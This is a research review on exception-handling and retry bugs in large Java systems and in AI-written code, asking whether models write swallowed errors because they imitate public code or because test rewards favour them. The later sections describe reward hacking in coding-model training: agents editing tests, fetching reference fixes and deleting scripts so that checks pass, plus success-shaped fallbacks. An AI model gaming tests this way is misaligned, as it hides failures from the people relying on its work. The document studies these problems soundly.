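```

This loop retries after permanent errors, such as an expired card. It doesn't wait between attempts and has no retry limit. It also repeats a write, so the customer may pay twice.

Stoica and colleagues read 70 reports of retry bugs from eight popular Java systems, including Kafka, Spark, Hive, HBase and parts of Hadoop. They searched the issue trackers for words like "retry" and "resubmit" and kept developer-confirmed bugs from 2018 to 2023 that had been fixed or had a patch.

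| What went wrong | Bugs out of 70 |
|---|---|
| Retried an error that would not go away | 9 |
| Did not retry an error that would have gone away | 8 |
| Had no retry, or had it switched off | 8 |
| Left no delay between attempts | 10 |
| Had a missing or wrong limit | 13 |
| Did not reset what the failed attempt had changed | 12 |
| Lost track of which attempt was running | 8 |
| Other | 2 |

In 16 of the 70 cases, the system retried too little, partly because programmers have to update lists of temporary errors by hand. Kafka has 74 error codes, and its developers left out one that should have triggered a retry. HBase relies on a library called ZooKeeper, which began to report a new kind of temporary error. Nobody noticed for more than a year that HBase wasn't retrying after it.

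In one missing-delay bug, a step failed while HBase was moving part of a table between servers. HBase kept retrying the step without a delay, which blocked every other procedure in the component that runs them. Restarting didn't help, because HBase saves the state of each procedure and resumed the failing one.

Some handlers enforce retry limits incorrectly. HDFS stopped retrying only when the number of attempts equalled the configured maximum, so it never stopped if the maximum was negative. YARN counted each attempt twice, so it gave up after half the attempts the user had asked for.

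The reset bugs are most like the double charge. HBase empties a table by deleting its files and creating new ones. If it failed partway through creating them, every retry failed because it tried to create files that the first attempt had already made.

Pauses between retries can also cause trouble if every client waits the same length of time. Pandey and Singh ran 100 AI agents against a simulated provider that briefly failed. The agents all retried at the same fixed interval, so they hit the provider's rate limit together each time, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. Their remedy is to lengthen the pause after each failure and add a random amount to it. The bounded retry shown earlier for `get_price` lengthens its pauses but doesn't randomize them, so clients that fail together would also retry together.

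Tests rarely catch these mistakes. About a tenth of the tests in the eight systems run code that could retry, but temporary errors almost never occur in a test environment. Only 0.1% to 0.5% of the tests deliberately trigger one, and most of those only check that the right handler catches it.

### Finding retry bugs with a language model

Stoica and colleagues then built a tool called Wasabi to find more retry bugs. The retries were hard to locate. None of the 70 bugs involved a dedicated retry library, and in 45% of the retries the program put the task back in a queue or stayed in the same state so that the step would run again, instead of using a loop. Names and comments were often the clearest sign that code was retrying something, so the researchers used a language model to help find retries.

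The researchers used CodeQL, a tool for running queries over source code, to find loops in which a handler leads back to the start of the loop and some name or text contains "retry". They also asked GPT-4, one file at a time, whether the code retried anything. Together the two methods found 323 places where code retries. GPT-4 found 84 retries that weren't loops, which the CodeQL query couldn't detect, but it missed about 100 retry loops, mostly in long files.

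Wasabi looks for bugs in those places by rerunning a project's existing tests while injecting exceptions into the retry code, either once or up to 100 times. If the code is still retrying after 100 exceptions, it probably has no limit. If it never sleeps between attempts, it has no delay. If the test ends with a different exception from the one injected, something probably went wrong during recovery.

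Wasabi also asks GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the code sleeps before it retries. Finally, it uses CodeQL to look for inconsistent retries. For example, if a project retries an exception in 17 of the 20 places where it could, the other three are worth checking.

| Method | Reports | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tests with injected exceptions | 63 | 42 |
| GPT-4 reading the code | 139 | 79 |
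| CodeQL looking for inconsistency | 9 | 8 |
| All three, without duplicates | 191 | 109 |

The count of 109 bugs is based on the researchers' judgement of which reports were real, not the developers'. Only 20 bugs turned up in both the tests and GPT-4's answers. The tests missed bugs in code that no existing test reached, while GPT-4 often missed them because it failed to detect the retry in a long file.

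Of GPT-4's 60 false alarms, 29 were about code that wasn't retrying anything. Another 16 occurred because GPT-4 was given one file at a time, so it could miss, for instance, a delay in a helper function in another file. GPT-4 is an old model now, and an agent that can open other files would probably avoid most of those 16. The GPT-4 calls cost about $8 per system, and the tests usually took around ten hours.

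Wasabi is much better at finding missing retry limits and delays than bugs in how a retry is carried out. It found only five of the latter, although that category made up 31% of the 70 reports. It also can't detect places where a retry is missing.

### How many of these bugs matter

Weimer looked for evidence that the flagged methods were worth fixing. He listed the first 100 mistakes his tool reported in a 2002 version of Eclipse, didn't tell the developers about them, and checked a 2004 version. The developers had fixed 43. That suggests the reports were useful, but he didn't compare this rate with how much other code changed over the same two years, and some of the 43 mistakes may have disappeared in unrelated rewrites.

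A developer of another program, Ptolemy II, rated the mistakes found in it on a five-point scale. About 45% got a 4 or 5, meaning definite bugs in code that people use, and the developers fixed those immediately. Another 44% were in little-used experimental code, and the rest were in tutorials or other people's code. The developer also said that leaks forced the team to reboot its long-running servers every day.

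In both programs, a little under half of the flagged methods needed fixing. Both results concern missing clean-up and may not apply to empty handlers, which are much easier to write on purpose. Checking whether files with more bad handlers have more defects would not settle the matter, because such files also tend to be longer and to deal with more outside systems, which would give them more defects anyway.

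Developers labeled about 15% of the 70 retry bugs Critical or Blocker, half the share in Chen and colleagues' sample of exception bugs. These labels are the only guide to how severe the retry bugs were.

### When an empty handler is correct

```python
try:
    os.remove(cache_file)
except FileNotFoundError:
    pass
```

The programmer wants the file gone, so if it's already gone there is nothing left to do. The handler is empty, but it catches only that case. `except OSError` would also hide a permission problem, and the old file would stay in use.

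An empty handler is fine when the error doesn't affect anything the program still needs, or when other code is sure to notice the problem. The empty `catch` around `conn.close()` in the Ohioedge example is probably harmless because the program has finished with the connection. The ReiserFS file system in Linux safely ignored the error code from one function because the next line checked whether the data had reached the disk.

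Deliberately ignoring an error can still be a mistake. Gunawi's doctoral thesis, *Towards Reliable Storage Systems*, quotes a comment from ext3: "There's no way of reporting error ... to userspace. So ignore it." (Userspace is where ordinary programs run.) The programmer had a reason for ignoring the error, but the user still wouldn't learn about it.

Common practice isn't a safe guide to correct error handling. In Linux, 53 of 54 calls to the function that unregisters a file system ignored its error code, and Gunawi and colleagues accept that this may be safe. But 22 of 29 calls to `filemap_fdatawait`, which waits for data to reach the disk, also ignored the result, and those callers had no other way to learn about a failed write. Wasabi's consistency check flags code that departs from a majority of two thirds or more, and eight of its nine reports were real bugs. But the same rule applied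 to `filemap_fdatawait` would have flagged the seven calls that kept the error code rather than the 22 that ignored it.

### What this means for the code that models learn from

Linux, Eclipse, Hibernate and HBase are all public, so they are probably in the data that code models train on. Bad handling is in the minority in this code overall, since 87% of the calls in the Linux study kept the error code, but it is concentrated in calls to certain functions. Most calls to `filemap_fdatawait` in that version of Linux ignore the result, so someone who learned to write file system code by imitating them would learn to ignore it too.

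Copying makes this worse. The Ohioedge file with the leaking query contained two more procedures with the same mistake. Good tests of error paths are much scarcer. If other projects resemble the eight that Stoica and colleagues studied, a model's training data contains very few tests that force a temporary error.

The counts above come from C and Java, and none of the rates is for Python, JavaScript, Go or Rust, although the LiteLLM bug shows that Python programs can leak in the same way. Tao, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *CATCHALL*, a paper on generating handlers with language models, that research on exception handling has paid particular attention to Java. They also list work on operating systems, cloud software, embedded systems and Android apps.

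The Java rates may not apply to Python, where these mistakes could be more or less common. Python has no checked exceptions, so nobody writes an empty handler to satisfy the compiler. But a Python function's signature doesn't list the exceptions it can raise, which makes a broad catch more tempting.

The projects are also unusual in being large, long-lived and mostly well reviewed. The counts leave out small web applications, scripts, notebooks, tutorials and private company code. Error handling in scripts and tutorials may well be worse, since little depends on it, and a model could learn to swallow errors from that code and then do the same in a payment system.

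## Measuring error handling in AI-written code

AI-written code contains many broad catches and swallowed errors. It is harder to tell whether it contains more of them than human code does. Reliable human code for comparison is scarce, and the published comparisons disagree, in large part because they count different things.

### Broad catches in AI commits

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined 302,579 commits (saved changes to a project's code) that five AI assistants made in 6,299 public GitHub repositories. The assistants were GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin. These tools often leave a trace in a commit's author information or message, such as a bot's login name or a "Co-authored-by" line. Two of the researchers checked 100 random commits and confirmed the attribution in 99. The repository of the other one was no longer available.

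For each commit, the team ran static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it) on the versions of the changed files from before and after the commit. They counted a problem as introduced only if it appeared after the commit, on a line the commit changed. They covered Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and left out tests, documentation and configuration files.

About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, for a total of 484,366 problems. AI commits most often broke the rule against broad exception handling, with 41,374 cases, or 8.5% of all problems and 14.9% of those in Python. Every case was in Python, because a `catch` block in JavaScript or TypeScript cannot specify an exception type and so catches everything.

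One case comes from ArchiveBox, a program for saving copies of web pages. Claude Code wrote this to load saved metadata:

```python
try:
    with open(json_path) as f:
        data = json.load(f)
except:
    pass
```

A bare `except:` catches everything, even the exception Python raises when a user presses Ctrl-C to stop the program. Here it suppresses the error from a damaged metadata file. The project fixed this one within hours, and the commit message mentions review comments from cubic-dev-ai, an automated reviewer.

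Of the 464,900 problems the team tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The share was similar for problems less than three months old (21.3%) and those more than nine months old (22.8%). This suggests that most problems that disappear do so early, so developers who miss a bad handler in the first weeks may well keep it.

The 22.7% covers every kind of problem, not just bad handlers. Developers didn't necessarily notice and fix the other 77%, because a problem also counts as gone if someone deleted or rewrote the file. Agents' code may be changed or removed quickly anyway. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compares 33,596 agent pull requests with 6,618 human ones and reports a median time to removal of 3 days for the named pieces of code that agents had added, versus 34 days for human ones. But Rahman and Shihab, cited in *Who Finishes the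 Job?* (2026), found that developers modify agent code less often than human code, and that the changes they do make are more often corrections.

None of this shows that AI code is worse than human code. Liu and colleagues left out a human baseline on purpose, because commits with no trace of AI may still contain AI code. Their study also missed AI commits that left no trace. When they checked 99 of the reported problems by hand, 85.9% were real.

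AI commits also removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748). Code smells are patterns that make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it, and the researchers counted broad catches among them. These totals don't rule out that AI commits removed as many broad catches as they introduced.

### Comparisons with human code

*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) compared AI-written and human-written files using a scanner with 15 checks for patterns such as returning a success message after a failed save. In a pilot with 300 files of each kind, the exception-handling check failed 61 times in the AI files and 43 times in the human ones. The human files came from only 21 repositories, compared with 126 for the AI files, and one file accounted for 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in human TypeScript.

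Parris therefore built a new human group from files in pull requests with no sign of AI. Parris matched these files to the AI files in language and size, and took no more than four from any repository.

| | 955 AI files | 955 human files |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the exception-handling check | 263 | 185 |
| Failed the fallback check | 33 | 35 |
| Failed the background-task check | 80 | 96 |
| High-severity findings, all checks | 415 | 231 |

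The failure figures appear to be counts of files, not individual findings, because the AI files had 65 low-severity findings, which only the fallback check produces, but just 33 fallback failures. If so, 28% of the AI files and 19% of the human files had at least one suspect handler. High-severity findings were 1.80 times as common per file in the AI code, but that figure covers all the checks, including some unrelated to handlers.

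Parris expected more fallbacks in AI code and found none. This is weak evidence either way, because tools have trouble recognising silent fallbacks.

Parris developed the scanner alone and derived its checks from a theory that training rewards code for not crashing. A tool built to find the mistakes this theory predicts in AI code could easily miss typical human ones. But the human files did slightly worse on several checks, so the scanner doesn't simply rate AI files lower. Parris also warns that not every flagged pattern is a defect.

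The matching did not control for other differences between the files, such as their purpose. The 955 AI files came from 135 repositories, about seven each, so a few careless projects could have raised the AI total. In Python, high-severity findings were about equally common in AI and human files in the pilot, but 2.27 times as common in AI files in the matched comparison. The exception-handling result is more reliable because AI files failed that check about 1.4 times as often as human files in both samples. It is the best evidence so far that AI code contains more bad handlers.

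CodeRabbit, which sells a code-review tool, examined 470 open-source pull requests in *Our new report* (2025), 320 with signs of AI co-authorship and 150 without. The AI group averaged 10.83 issues per pull request and the other group 6.45. Gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common in the AI group, and CodeRabbit describes them mostly as omissions, such as missing checks for empty ("null") values and missing exception logic. The counts are per pull request, so if the AI pull requests were longer, they would have had more issues of every kind.

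CodeRabbit has also described this finding in the opposite way. Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?* (2026), which CodeRabbit sponsored, reports that the AI pull requests were "almost twice as likely to check for errors". The first version is probably right. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, a summary of the full report, adds that mistakes with null values rose by a similar amount, which fits missing checks better than extra ones. Still, the category is poor evidence about error handlers because CodeRabbit has described it both ways.

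In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) looked for bugs that surfaced after the code was merged. They sampled 2,275 merged agent pull requests and 2,275 merged human ones from the same Python repositories and periods. They then searched for later commits with words like "fix" or "crash" in the message and used a tracing tool to find the earlier commits that introduced the bugs.

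The team divided each repository's time with agents into four equal quarters. In every quarter, a smaller share of agent pull requests than of human ones introduced a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter, and even then it was negligible in size. So the agents' merged code was probably not much buggier than human code overall.

The result is weak evidence about handlers. In an earlier test, only 39% of the commits the tracing tool blamed had introduced a bug, and the tool found only 67% of the commits that had. Errors this large tend to make any two groups look alike. The method also detects only bugs that somebody noticed and fixed, so it probably misses many swallowed errors. Agents in this data worked mostly on repetitive, well-defined tasks such as documentation and dependency updates, which may carry less risk.

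In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took 787,562 functions from public Python, Java and C projects, gave language models each function's description and signature (its name and parameters), and compared the results with the human originals. The AI functions were about half as long (in Python, an average of 6.6 lines against 12.8) and branched less. The researchers think the models left out error handling, edge cases and parameter checks.

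Catching a generic exception was among the five most common problems in the human Java code, with about 10,000 cases, but not in any model's Java code. In Python, raising a new exception without linking the original was also a top-five problem for humans but not for any model. However, DeepSeek-Coder's C code had 17,010 unchecked return values, more than twice the total number of checking mistakes in the human C code, even though the model's functions were about a quarter as long.

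The models were old or fairly small (GPT-3.5 among them) and had no context from the surrounding project, so today's coding agents may well behave differently. According to *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026), likely AI-generated code that developers accepted into real projects is structurally similar to matched human code.

### Too many handlers or too few

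The counts by Liu's team and by Parris suggest that AI models catch too much, while those by CodeRabbit and by Improta's team suggest that they handle too little. Both can be true of the same function:

```python
def import_orders(path, db):
    try:
        with open(path) as f:
            orders = json.load(f)
    except Exception:
        orders = []
    for order in orders:
        db.insert("orders", order)
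```

If the file is missing, this function should pass the error to its caller. Instead it imports nothing and appears to have worked. If the database fails on the fortieth order, the function should undo the first 39, or at least record where it stopped, but it has no code for that. Running the import again would insert the first 39 orders a second time.

Static analysis flags the broad catch. It has no rule that notices the missing clean-up, which a careful reviewer might. Every call that can fail falls into one of these four groups:

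| | The code has a handler | The code has no handler |
|---|---|---|
| An error should be handled here | Correct, or handled badly | Missing handler |
| An error should propagate | Unneeded handler | Correct |

A fair measurement reports separate rates for unneeded and missing error handlers. The first is the number of unneeded handlers divided by the number of calls whose errors should propagate. The second is the number of missing handlers divided by the number of calls whose errors need handling on the spot. A model can do badly on both, and an instruction such as "handle all errors" could lower the rate of missing handlers while raising the rate of unneeded ones.

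Some evidence suggests that agents are too defensive in general. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) cites work by Luo and colleagues in which leading models took defensive steps in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs even though the task ruled those steps out. Defensive steps include rerunning a test on unchanged code, so this range is not a rate of unneeded error handlers.

### What a fair comparison needs

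Code with more handlers will tend to have more bad ones. Suppose AI wrote 1,000 files containing 2,000 handlers, of which 600 are broad, and people wrote 1,000 similar files containing 1,000 handlers, of which 400 are broad. The AI code has 50% more broad handlers per file, but a smaller share of its handlers are broad (30% against 40%). The rate per file is useful for estimating how much there is to clean up, and the rate per handler is useful for judging how well the author writes handlers.

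Parris's 28% and 19% could mean that AI files have worse handlers or that they have more of them. In Improta's comparison, short functions had fewer places for a bad handler. A program with no error handling has no broad catches, so it would get a perfect score on a count of them.

The human code also has to be comparable to the AI code. Improta's team matched the task but removed the surrounding project. Mazloomzadeh's team matched the project and the period but not the task, and Parris matched the language and the file size. A cleaner design would give people and agents the same tasks in the same repository, then test how each version handles failures such as a missing file or an unavailable database. This would also avoid relying on static analysis to recognise bad handlers. It would be expensive, because people would have to repeat work that an agent had already done.

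### Measuring one codebase

To see how its own AI-written code compares, a team first needs to identify that code. From now on, it can have every agent add a "Co-authored-by" line with the model's name to each commit. For older commits, it can use the rules from Liu and colleagues, which check bot logins, author names, email addresses and "Co-authored-by" lines. These rules find only the commits where the AI left a trace, so the team should label the rest "unknown" instead of assuming that people wrote them. It should also attribute changed lines rather than whole files, because an agent that edits three lines of an old file did not write the error handlers in the rest of it.

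The human control should be changes of similar size from the same codebase and months, in the same language and kind of module. If AI writes nearly all the code, there may be too few of these. The team can then use code from before it adopted AI, as long as it uses the version first merged. Years of later fixes would make the human code look better than it was.

If a codebase has no usable human-written code, the team can compare its own rate from month to month or between models. It also needs these comparisons to judge whether a new instruction or check has helped.

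The next step is to count all the handlers, including the good ones. For Python, this script counts every handler and the broad ones among them:

```python
import ast, sys

def is_broad(handler):
    if handler.type is None:
        return True
    names = [n.id for n in ast.walk(handler.type) if isinstance(n, ast.Name)]
    return "Exception" in names or "BaseException" in names

total = broad = 0
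for path in sys.argv[1:]:
    with open(path, encoding="utf-8") as f:
        tree = ast.parse(f.read())
    for node in ast.walk(tree):
        if isinstance(node, ast.ExceptHandler):
            total += 1
            broad += is_broad(node)
print(broad, "broad out of", total, "handlers")
```

The script stops at any file it cannot parse, because silently skipping files would lower the count. Running it on the changed files before and after each commit shows how much the commit changed both numbers. The two rates are the number of broad handlers divided by the total number of handlers, and the number of broad handlers divided by the number of files.

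The script flags handlers that catch `Exception`, add context and raise the error again, even though these are usually fine. It misses narrow handlers that return a made-up price, and it can't detect missing handlers. People therefore have to read a random sample that includes flagged handlers, unflagged handlers, and file, network and database calls that have no handler. Two people should label each case separately, without knowing who wrote the code.

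Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) did this kind of labelling carefully in *AI-Generated Code Issues*. They collected 914 commits whose messages seemed to attribute a problem to AI, and two people read each commit independently. They labelled problems they could not identify "Unclear". When a message such as "fix bugs by Cursor" could mean that the AI had either written the bugs or found them, they looked for evidence in the repository and rejected the case if there was none.

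*ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of needless defensive work by coding agents, has a useful test for unneeded error handlers. The reader finds a fact that already rules out the error and asks whether the handler would be reasonable if that fact were absent. For example, a function might set `config["port"]` and, three lines later, wrap the reading of `config["port"]` in an `except KeyError`. The handler would make sense without the earlier line, but that line ensures the key exists, so the handler is unneeded.

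The team can then correct the script's count. Suppose the script flags 200 of 1,000 handlers, and the readers judge that 85% of the flagged handlers in the sample are bad and 5% of the unflagged ones are. The estimate is then 170 bad handlers among the 200 flagged and 40 among the other 800, for a total of 210, or 21%.

If 20 of 100 sampled handlers are bad, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%. Reliably distinguishing a 20% rate from a 30% rate takes about 300 handlers from each group. Handlers in the same file tend to resemble each other, so the sample should cover many files. Recalculating the result without the worst file is also worthwhile, because a single file can reverse a comparison, as one did for TypeScript in Parris's pilot.

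## Why models write handlers this way: training code or rewards

AI models could pick up bad error handling at either stage of their training. In pretraining, they may copy it from public code, which contains plenty of empty handlers and broad catches. In reinforcement learning, they may learn that code which hides its errors passes more tests. These two explanations, imitation and rewards, predict different things:

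| | Imitation | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Models with pretraining only | Write bad handlers about as often as public code does | Write fewer than they will after reinforcement learning |
| Effect of reinforcement learning | Little change | More bad handlers |
| Where the habit is strongest | Where human code is worst | Where the training tests are shallow |

Both explanations could be partly right. Reinforcement learning strengthens things a model already does some of the time, so a model may learn bad handlers from public code, and rewards may then make them more common.

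### Models repeat known bugs

The evidence for imitation comes from experiments in which researchers take a bug that someone later fixed, cut the file off just before the faulty line, and ask a model to continue it. They then check whether the model wrote the bug, the fix or something else.

Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, tried this on 16,899 single-statement bugs from open-source Java projects. The largest model they tested, a version of Codex (the OpenAI model then behind GitHub Copilot), wrote the known bug 4,452 times (26%) and the known fix 2,267 times (13%). The other completions matched neither, and about 90% of the 401 that the researchers read were wrong in some other way. Models from two other families wrote the bug 1.3 to 2.1 times as often as the fix. Developers had fixed all these bugs by February 2019, before OpenAI collected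 Codex's training data, so the corrected code was already public.

The two-to-one ratio is good evidence that models imitate programmers' mistakes, but it doesn't show that models write more bugs than people do. The data set contains only lines that a programmer got wrong, so the human error rate on it is 100%, compared with 26% for Codex. A model that predicts what a typical programmer would write next will often make a mistake where a programmer made one.

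Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, ran a similar test with seven models on 546 bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection of real Java bugs. They compared the first line each model wrote with the buggy line and the fixed line, and scored the similarity:

| Model | Exactly the fix | Exactly the bug | Closer to the fix | Closer to the bug | Like neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
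| GPT-4o | 151 | 152 | 26 | 32 | 185 |
| GPT-3.5 | 125 | 91 | 101 | 87 | 142 |
| GPT-4 | 67 | 59 | 107 | 95 | 218 |
| Four open models together | 152 | 113 | 325 | 414 | 1,177 |

Across the seven models, 1,054 completions were right or nearly right and 1,043 were buggy or nearly buggy. Exact fixes outnumbered exact bugs by 495 to 415, unlike in the Codex experiment. The paper's headline figure is that 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, but its counts give 415 out of 1,043, or about 40%.

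The models did worse on lines that had once contained a bug than on ordinary lines from the same files. GPT-4 exactly reproduced 12% of the once-buggy lines, compared with 30% of the ordinary ones.

GPT-4o seems to have memorised a good deal of Defects4J, since more than half of its completions exactly matched either the buggy or the fixed version of the code. Guo and colleagues repeated the test on ConDefects, a collection of bugs from October 2021 to September 2023 that models are less likely to have seen. The share of GPT-4o's completions that exactly matched the bug fell from 28% to 6%, and the share that exactly matched the fix fell from 28% to 11%. The two collections contain different code, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

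They also tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning. It wrote 65 exact bugs and 76 exact fixes, much like GPT-4. Reinforcement learning evidently didn't remove the tendency to repeat known bugs.

### Whether the bug has to be in the training data

Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, checked whether each bug and its fix had been in the training data by searching for both in Stack v2, a huge public code collection. They used the same 16,899 Java bugs as Jesse's team. They then tested five small open models trained on some or all of that collection. These were base models, pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions.

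The training data contained neither the bug nor its fix for 67% of the bugs. It contained only the fix for 14%, only the bug for 7%, and both for 13%. The models wrote five completions for each case and reproduced the bug most often when the data contained only the bug. Having only the fix in the data helped very little.

The models wrote the bug more often than the fix even when they had seen neither in training, so they must have learned general habits that lead to the same mistake, as well as memorising particular lines. Rewards can't be the cause, because these models, like several in the earlier studies, were not trained with reinforcement learning.

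The models' probabilities contained some information about which version was right. Al-Kaswan and colleagues compared the probability the model gave to the least likely piece of text in each version. The fix scored higher in 77% to 79% of cases, even when only the bug had been in the training data. Other measures, such as the average probability, favoured the bug in those cases. The models still wrote the bug more often when they generated code.

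Bugs that last longer also seem more likely to appear in training data without their fix. Those that did had survived for an average of 14,152 commits, three times as long as bugs for which neither the buggy nor the fixed code appeared. Swallowed errors seldom cause a visible failure, so they are likely to last a long time, and public code probably contains many that nobody has corrected.

These experiments have little direct bearing on handlers, however. Only two of the 546 corrected lines in the Defects4J test throw an exception. Guo and colleagues also left out every fix that added or deleted code. That rule would exclude the HBase fix, which added a retry to a handler that only logged the error. Jesse's and Al-Kaswan's teams kept only single-statement changes. It is reasonable to expect models to copy bad handlers as they copy other bugs, but these studies didn't test that.

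If models were simply imitating their training code, we would also expect AI and human code to have similar rates of bad handlers. Parris found a higher rate in AI files (28%, against 19% in human files), which is some evidence against imitation. But the human files came from pull requests, and models also train on scripts and tutorials, where error handling may be worse, so a model that imitated its training data faithfully could still do worse than the average pull request.

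### How test rewards favour swallowed errors

The argument for rewards needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose a model in reinforcement learning earns 1 if its code passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Two probabilities matter:

- *q* is the chance that the code hits an error while the tests are running.
- *d* is the chance that, after such an error, a default value still satisfies the tests.

For now, this analysis assumes that the code passes whenever no error occurs, and that no test checks what happens after an error. If an error occurs with probability *q*, code that raises it passes with probability 1 − *q*. Code that swallows the error and returns a default also passes when the default is good enough, which happens with probability *d* when there is an error, so its chance of passing is 1 − *q* + *qd*. The advantage of swallowing the error is therefore *qd*, which can be zero but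 never negative.

The `get_price` function from earlier shows where the two numbers come from. The test database is working, so errors during training will mostly be the model's own mistakes, such as a misspelled column name. If the function raises the `KeyError`, the checkout page crashes and the test fails. If it catches the error and returns 0, a test that only checks whether the page loads will pass, so *d* is close to 1, while a test that checks for a total of 29.97 will fail, so *d* is 0.

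| Situation | *q* | *d* | Raising passes | Swallowing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, shallow tests | 0.40 | 0.50 | 60% | 80% |
| Hard task, strict tests | 0.40 | 0.05 | 60% | 62% |
| Easy task, shallow tests | 0.05 | 0.50 | 95% | 97.5% |
| No errors under test | 0 | any | 100% | 100% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The incentive is strongest when the model often makes mistakes and the tests check little.

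This would also explain why the catches are broad. A handler for `ConnectionError` gets no extra reward when the database is always up. To hide the model's misspelled key, a handler must also catch `KeyError`, and `except Exception` hides nearly every mistake the model might make.

Even a small advantage can add up over training. As a rough model, suppose each round of training scales each coding style's frequency in proportion to its pass rate, and swallowing starts in 5% of attempts. Swallowing then reaches about 34% of attempts after eight rounds on the hard task with shallow tests, and after about 90 rounds on the easy task. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they also respond to differences in reward.

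This calculation leaves out the cost in production. Suppose the shop looks up a million prices a month and the database fails on one lookup in 10,000. If the code raises the error, 100 customers see an apology. If it returns 0, the shop gives away 100 orders, worth perhaps $5,000. The reward would be the same if the orders were worth $5 million, because *q* and *d* depend only on what happens during testing.

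Tests that deliberately cause an error can reverse the incentive. Suppose a fraction *t* of tasks include a test that makes the database fail and expects a `ConnectionError`. Code that swallows the error always fails that test, so its overall chance of passing becomes (1 − *t*)(1 − *q* + *qd*). With shallow tests, raising the error becomes the better strategy once *t* exceeds about 2.6% for the easy task and 25% for the hard task. Human test suites may well fall short of these thresholds. In the Java systems that Stoica and colleagues studied, at most 0.5% of tests deliberately triggered a temporary error, although the share of training tasks with such a test could be higher because a single task may run many tests.

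### When the tests never reach the handler

The last row of the table probably describes a lot of real code. If no error occurs during testing, the handler never runs, and every version of it earns the same reward. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* proves more generally that if every action a model might take at some step is equally likely to lead to success, an outcome reward contributes nothing to the average update for that step.

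If an outside failure, such as a dropped connection, never occurs during training with rewards, the model writes the handler the way it learned to from public code or later fine-tuning, whether or not that way is correct. Rewards can therefore explain broad catches that hide the model's own mistakes during training, but they explain much less about handlers for these outside failures.

Training environments can have outside failures too, though. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for coding agents, reports problems with incomplete builds and tests that needed network access. If a test environment lacks a service that the code depends on, returning a made-up default value may be the only way to pass. The reward would then favour silent fallbacks for outside failures as well.

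### Claims from practitioners

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, popularised the reward explanation. In a post on X on 9 October 2025, Karpathy (2025) wrote that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions", however unlikely the exception, and asked for better rewards. He wondered what labs were doing in reinforcement learning but didn't claim to know. His example was a function that divides two numbers, with an absurd amount of defensive code.

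The replies add a few anecdotes. One programmer reported that all the recent major models invent values so that a function can never fail. Another found that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, no longer produced the "bonanza of swallowed exceptions" seen in earlier versions. A third wanted to see the prompt that produced the division function. That is a fair request, because a prompt that asks for robust code may lead to this kind of function.

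Many programmers who use these tools argue that reinforcement learning punishes crashes and failed tests, so the model learns to log a warning, return a default and carry on. They often add that models guard against things that cannot happen, such as a missing dictionary key that the code has just set. These programmers work with the models every day, so they are probably right about what the models write. But their explanation of the cause is a guess, because they can't see the training.

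Parris calls the argument the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis and proposes a somewhat different mechanism, in which the rewards come mainly from human raters. A rater marks a program down heavily if it crashes, but may not notice that a plausible result is wrong. The same arithmetic applies if *d* is the chance that the rater is satisfied. The effect could be even larger, because raters seldom check a result as strictly as a good test does.

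The evidence for the hypothesis is thin. Parris formed it after repeatedly noticing the pattern in six company systems being developed with AI tools. A scan of those systems produced 1,239 findings of broad exception suppression in 1,643 files, more than for any other check. But Parris designed the checks with that environment in mind, and the scan included no human-written code for comparison. The later matched comparison is better evidence, but it did not find the excess of fallbacks that the hypothesis also predicts.

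Parris also asked a language model to review three files that the scanner had flagged. For two of them, the model judged that the code passed every check the scanner had marked as failed. Parris suggests that models may overlook hidden failures when reviewing code, just as they introduce them when writing it. Nobody independently checked which verdicts were right, so the scanner may instead have flagged too much.

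A third possibility is that rewards favour long answers. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, cites research in which a reward for length alone reproduced most of the gains from training on human preferences. It also cites evidence that GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, can make responses longer, especially wrong ones. A model biased towards length might write more of everything, including handlers. If so, AI code would have more bad handlers per file, but not a larger share of handlers that are bad, which is another reason to measure both rates.

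### What developers report about their training

Developers use test results as rewards when training coding models. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from Alibaba, calls unit tests a "reliable and scalable learning signal" and describes extending this training from programming contests to a wider range of realistic tasks. It also mentions a "reward-hacking blocker", a defence against models earning the reward without doing the task properly.

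Other developers have also found models passing in unintended ways during this kind of training. *LEGO-RL* reports that, before defences were added, agents read the project's history, which could contain the answer, at rates between 4.6% and 20.5%. Agents edited the test files at rates between 2.4% and 19.4%, and 1.9% downloaded the reference fix.

*Lightweight Yet Secure* (2026), on training small models to find and repair problems in scripts, offers a closer parallel. It describes the risk that a model will delete most or all of a script so that no problems remain in it. Like swallowing an error, this removes the evidence of a problem without solving it.

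None of these reports mentions error handlers. The closest thing to an admission is in OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*, which recommends telling the coding agent not to add broad `try`/`catch` blocks or "success-shaped fallbacks". OpenAI repeats the instruction in its guide for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI probably included it because its models tended to write such code, but the guides don't explain why.

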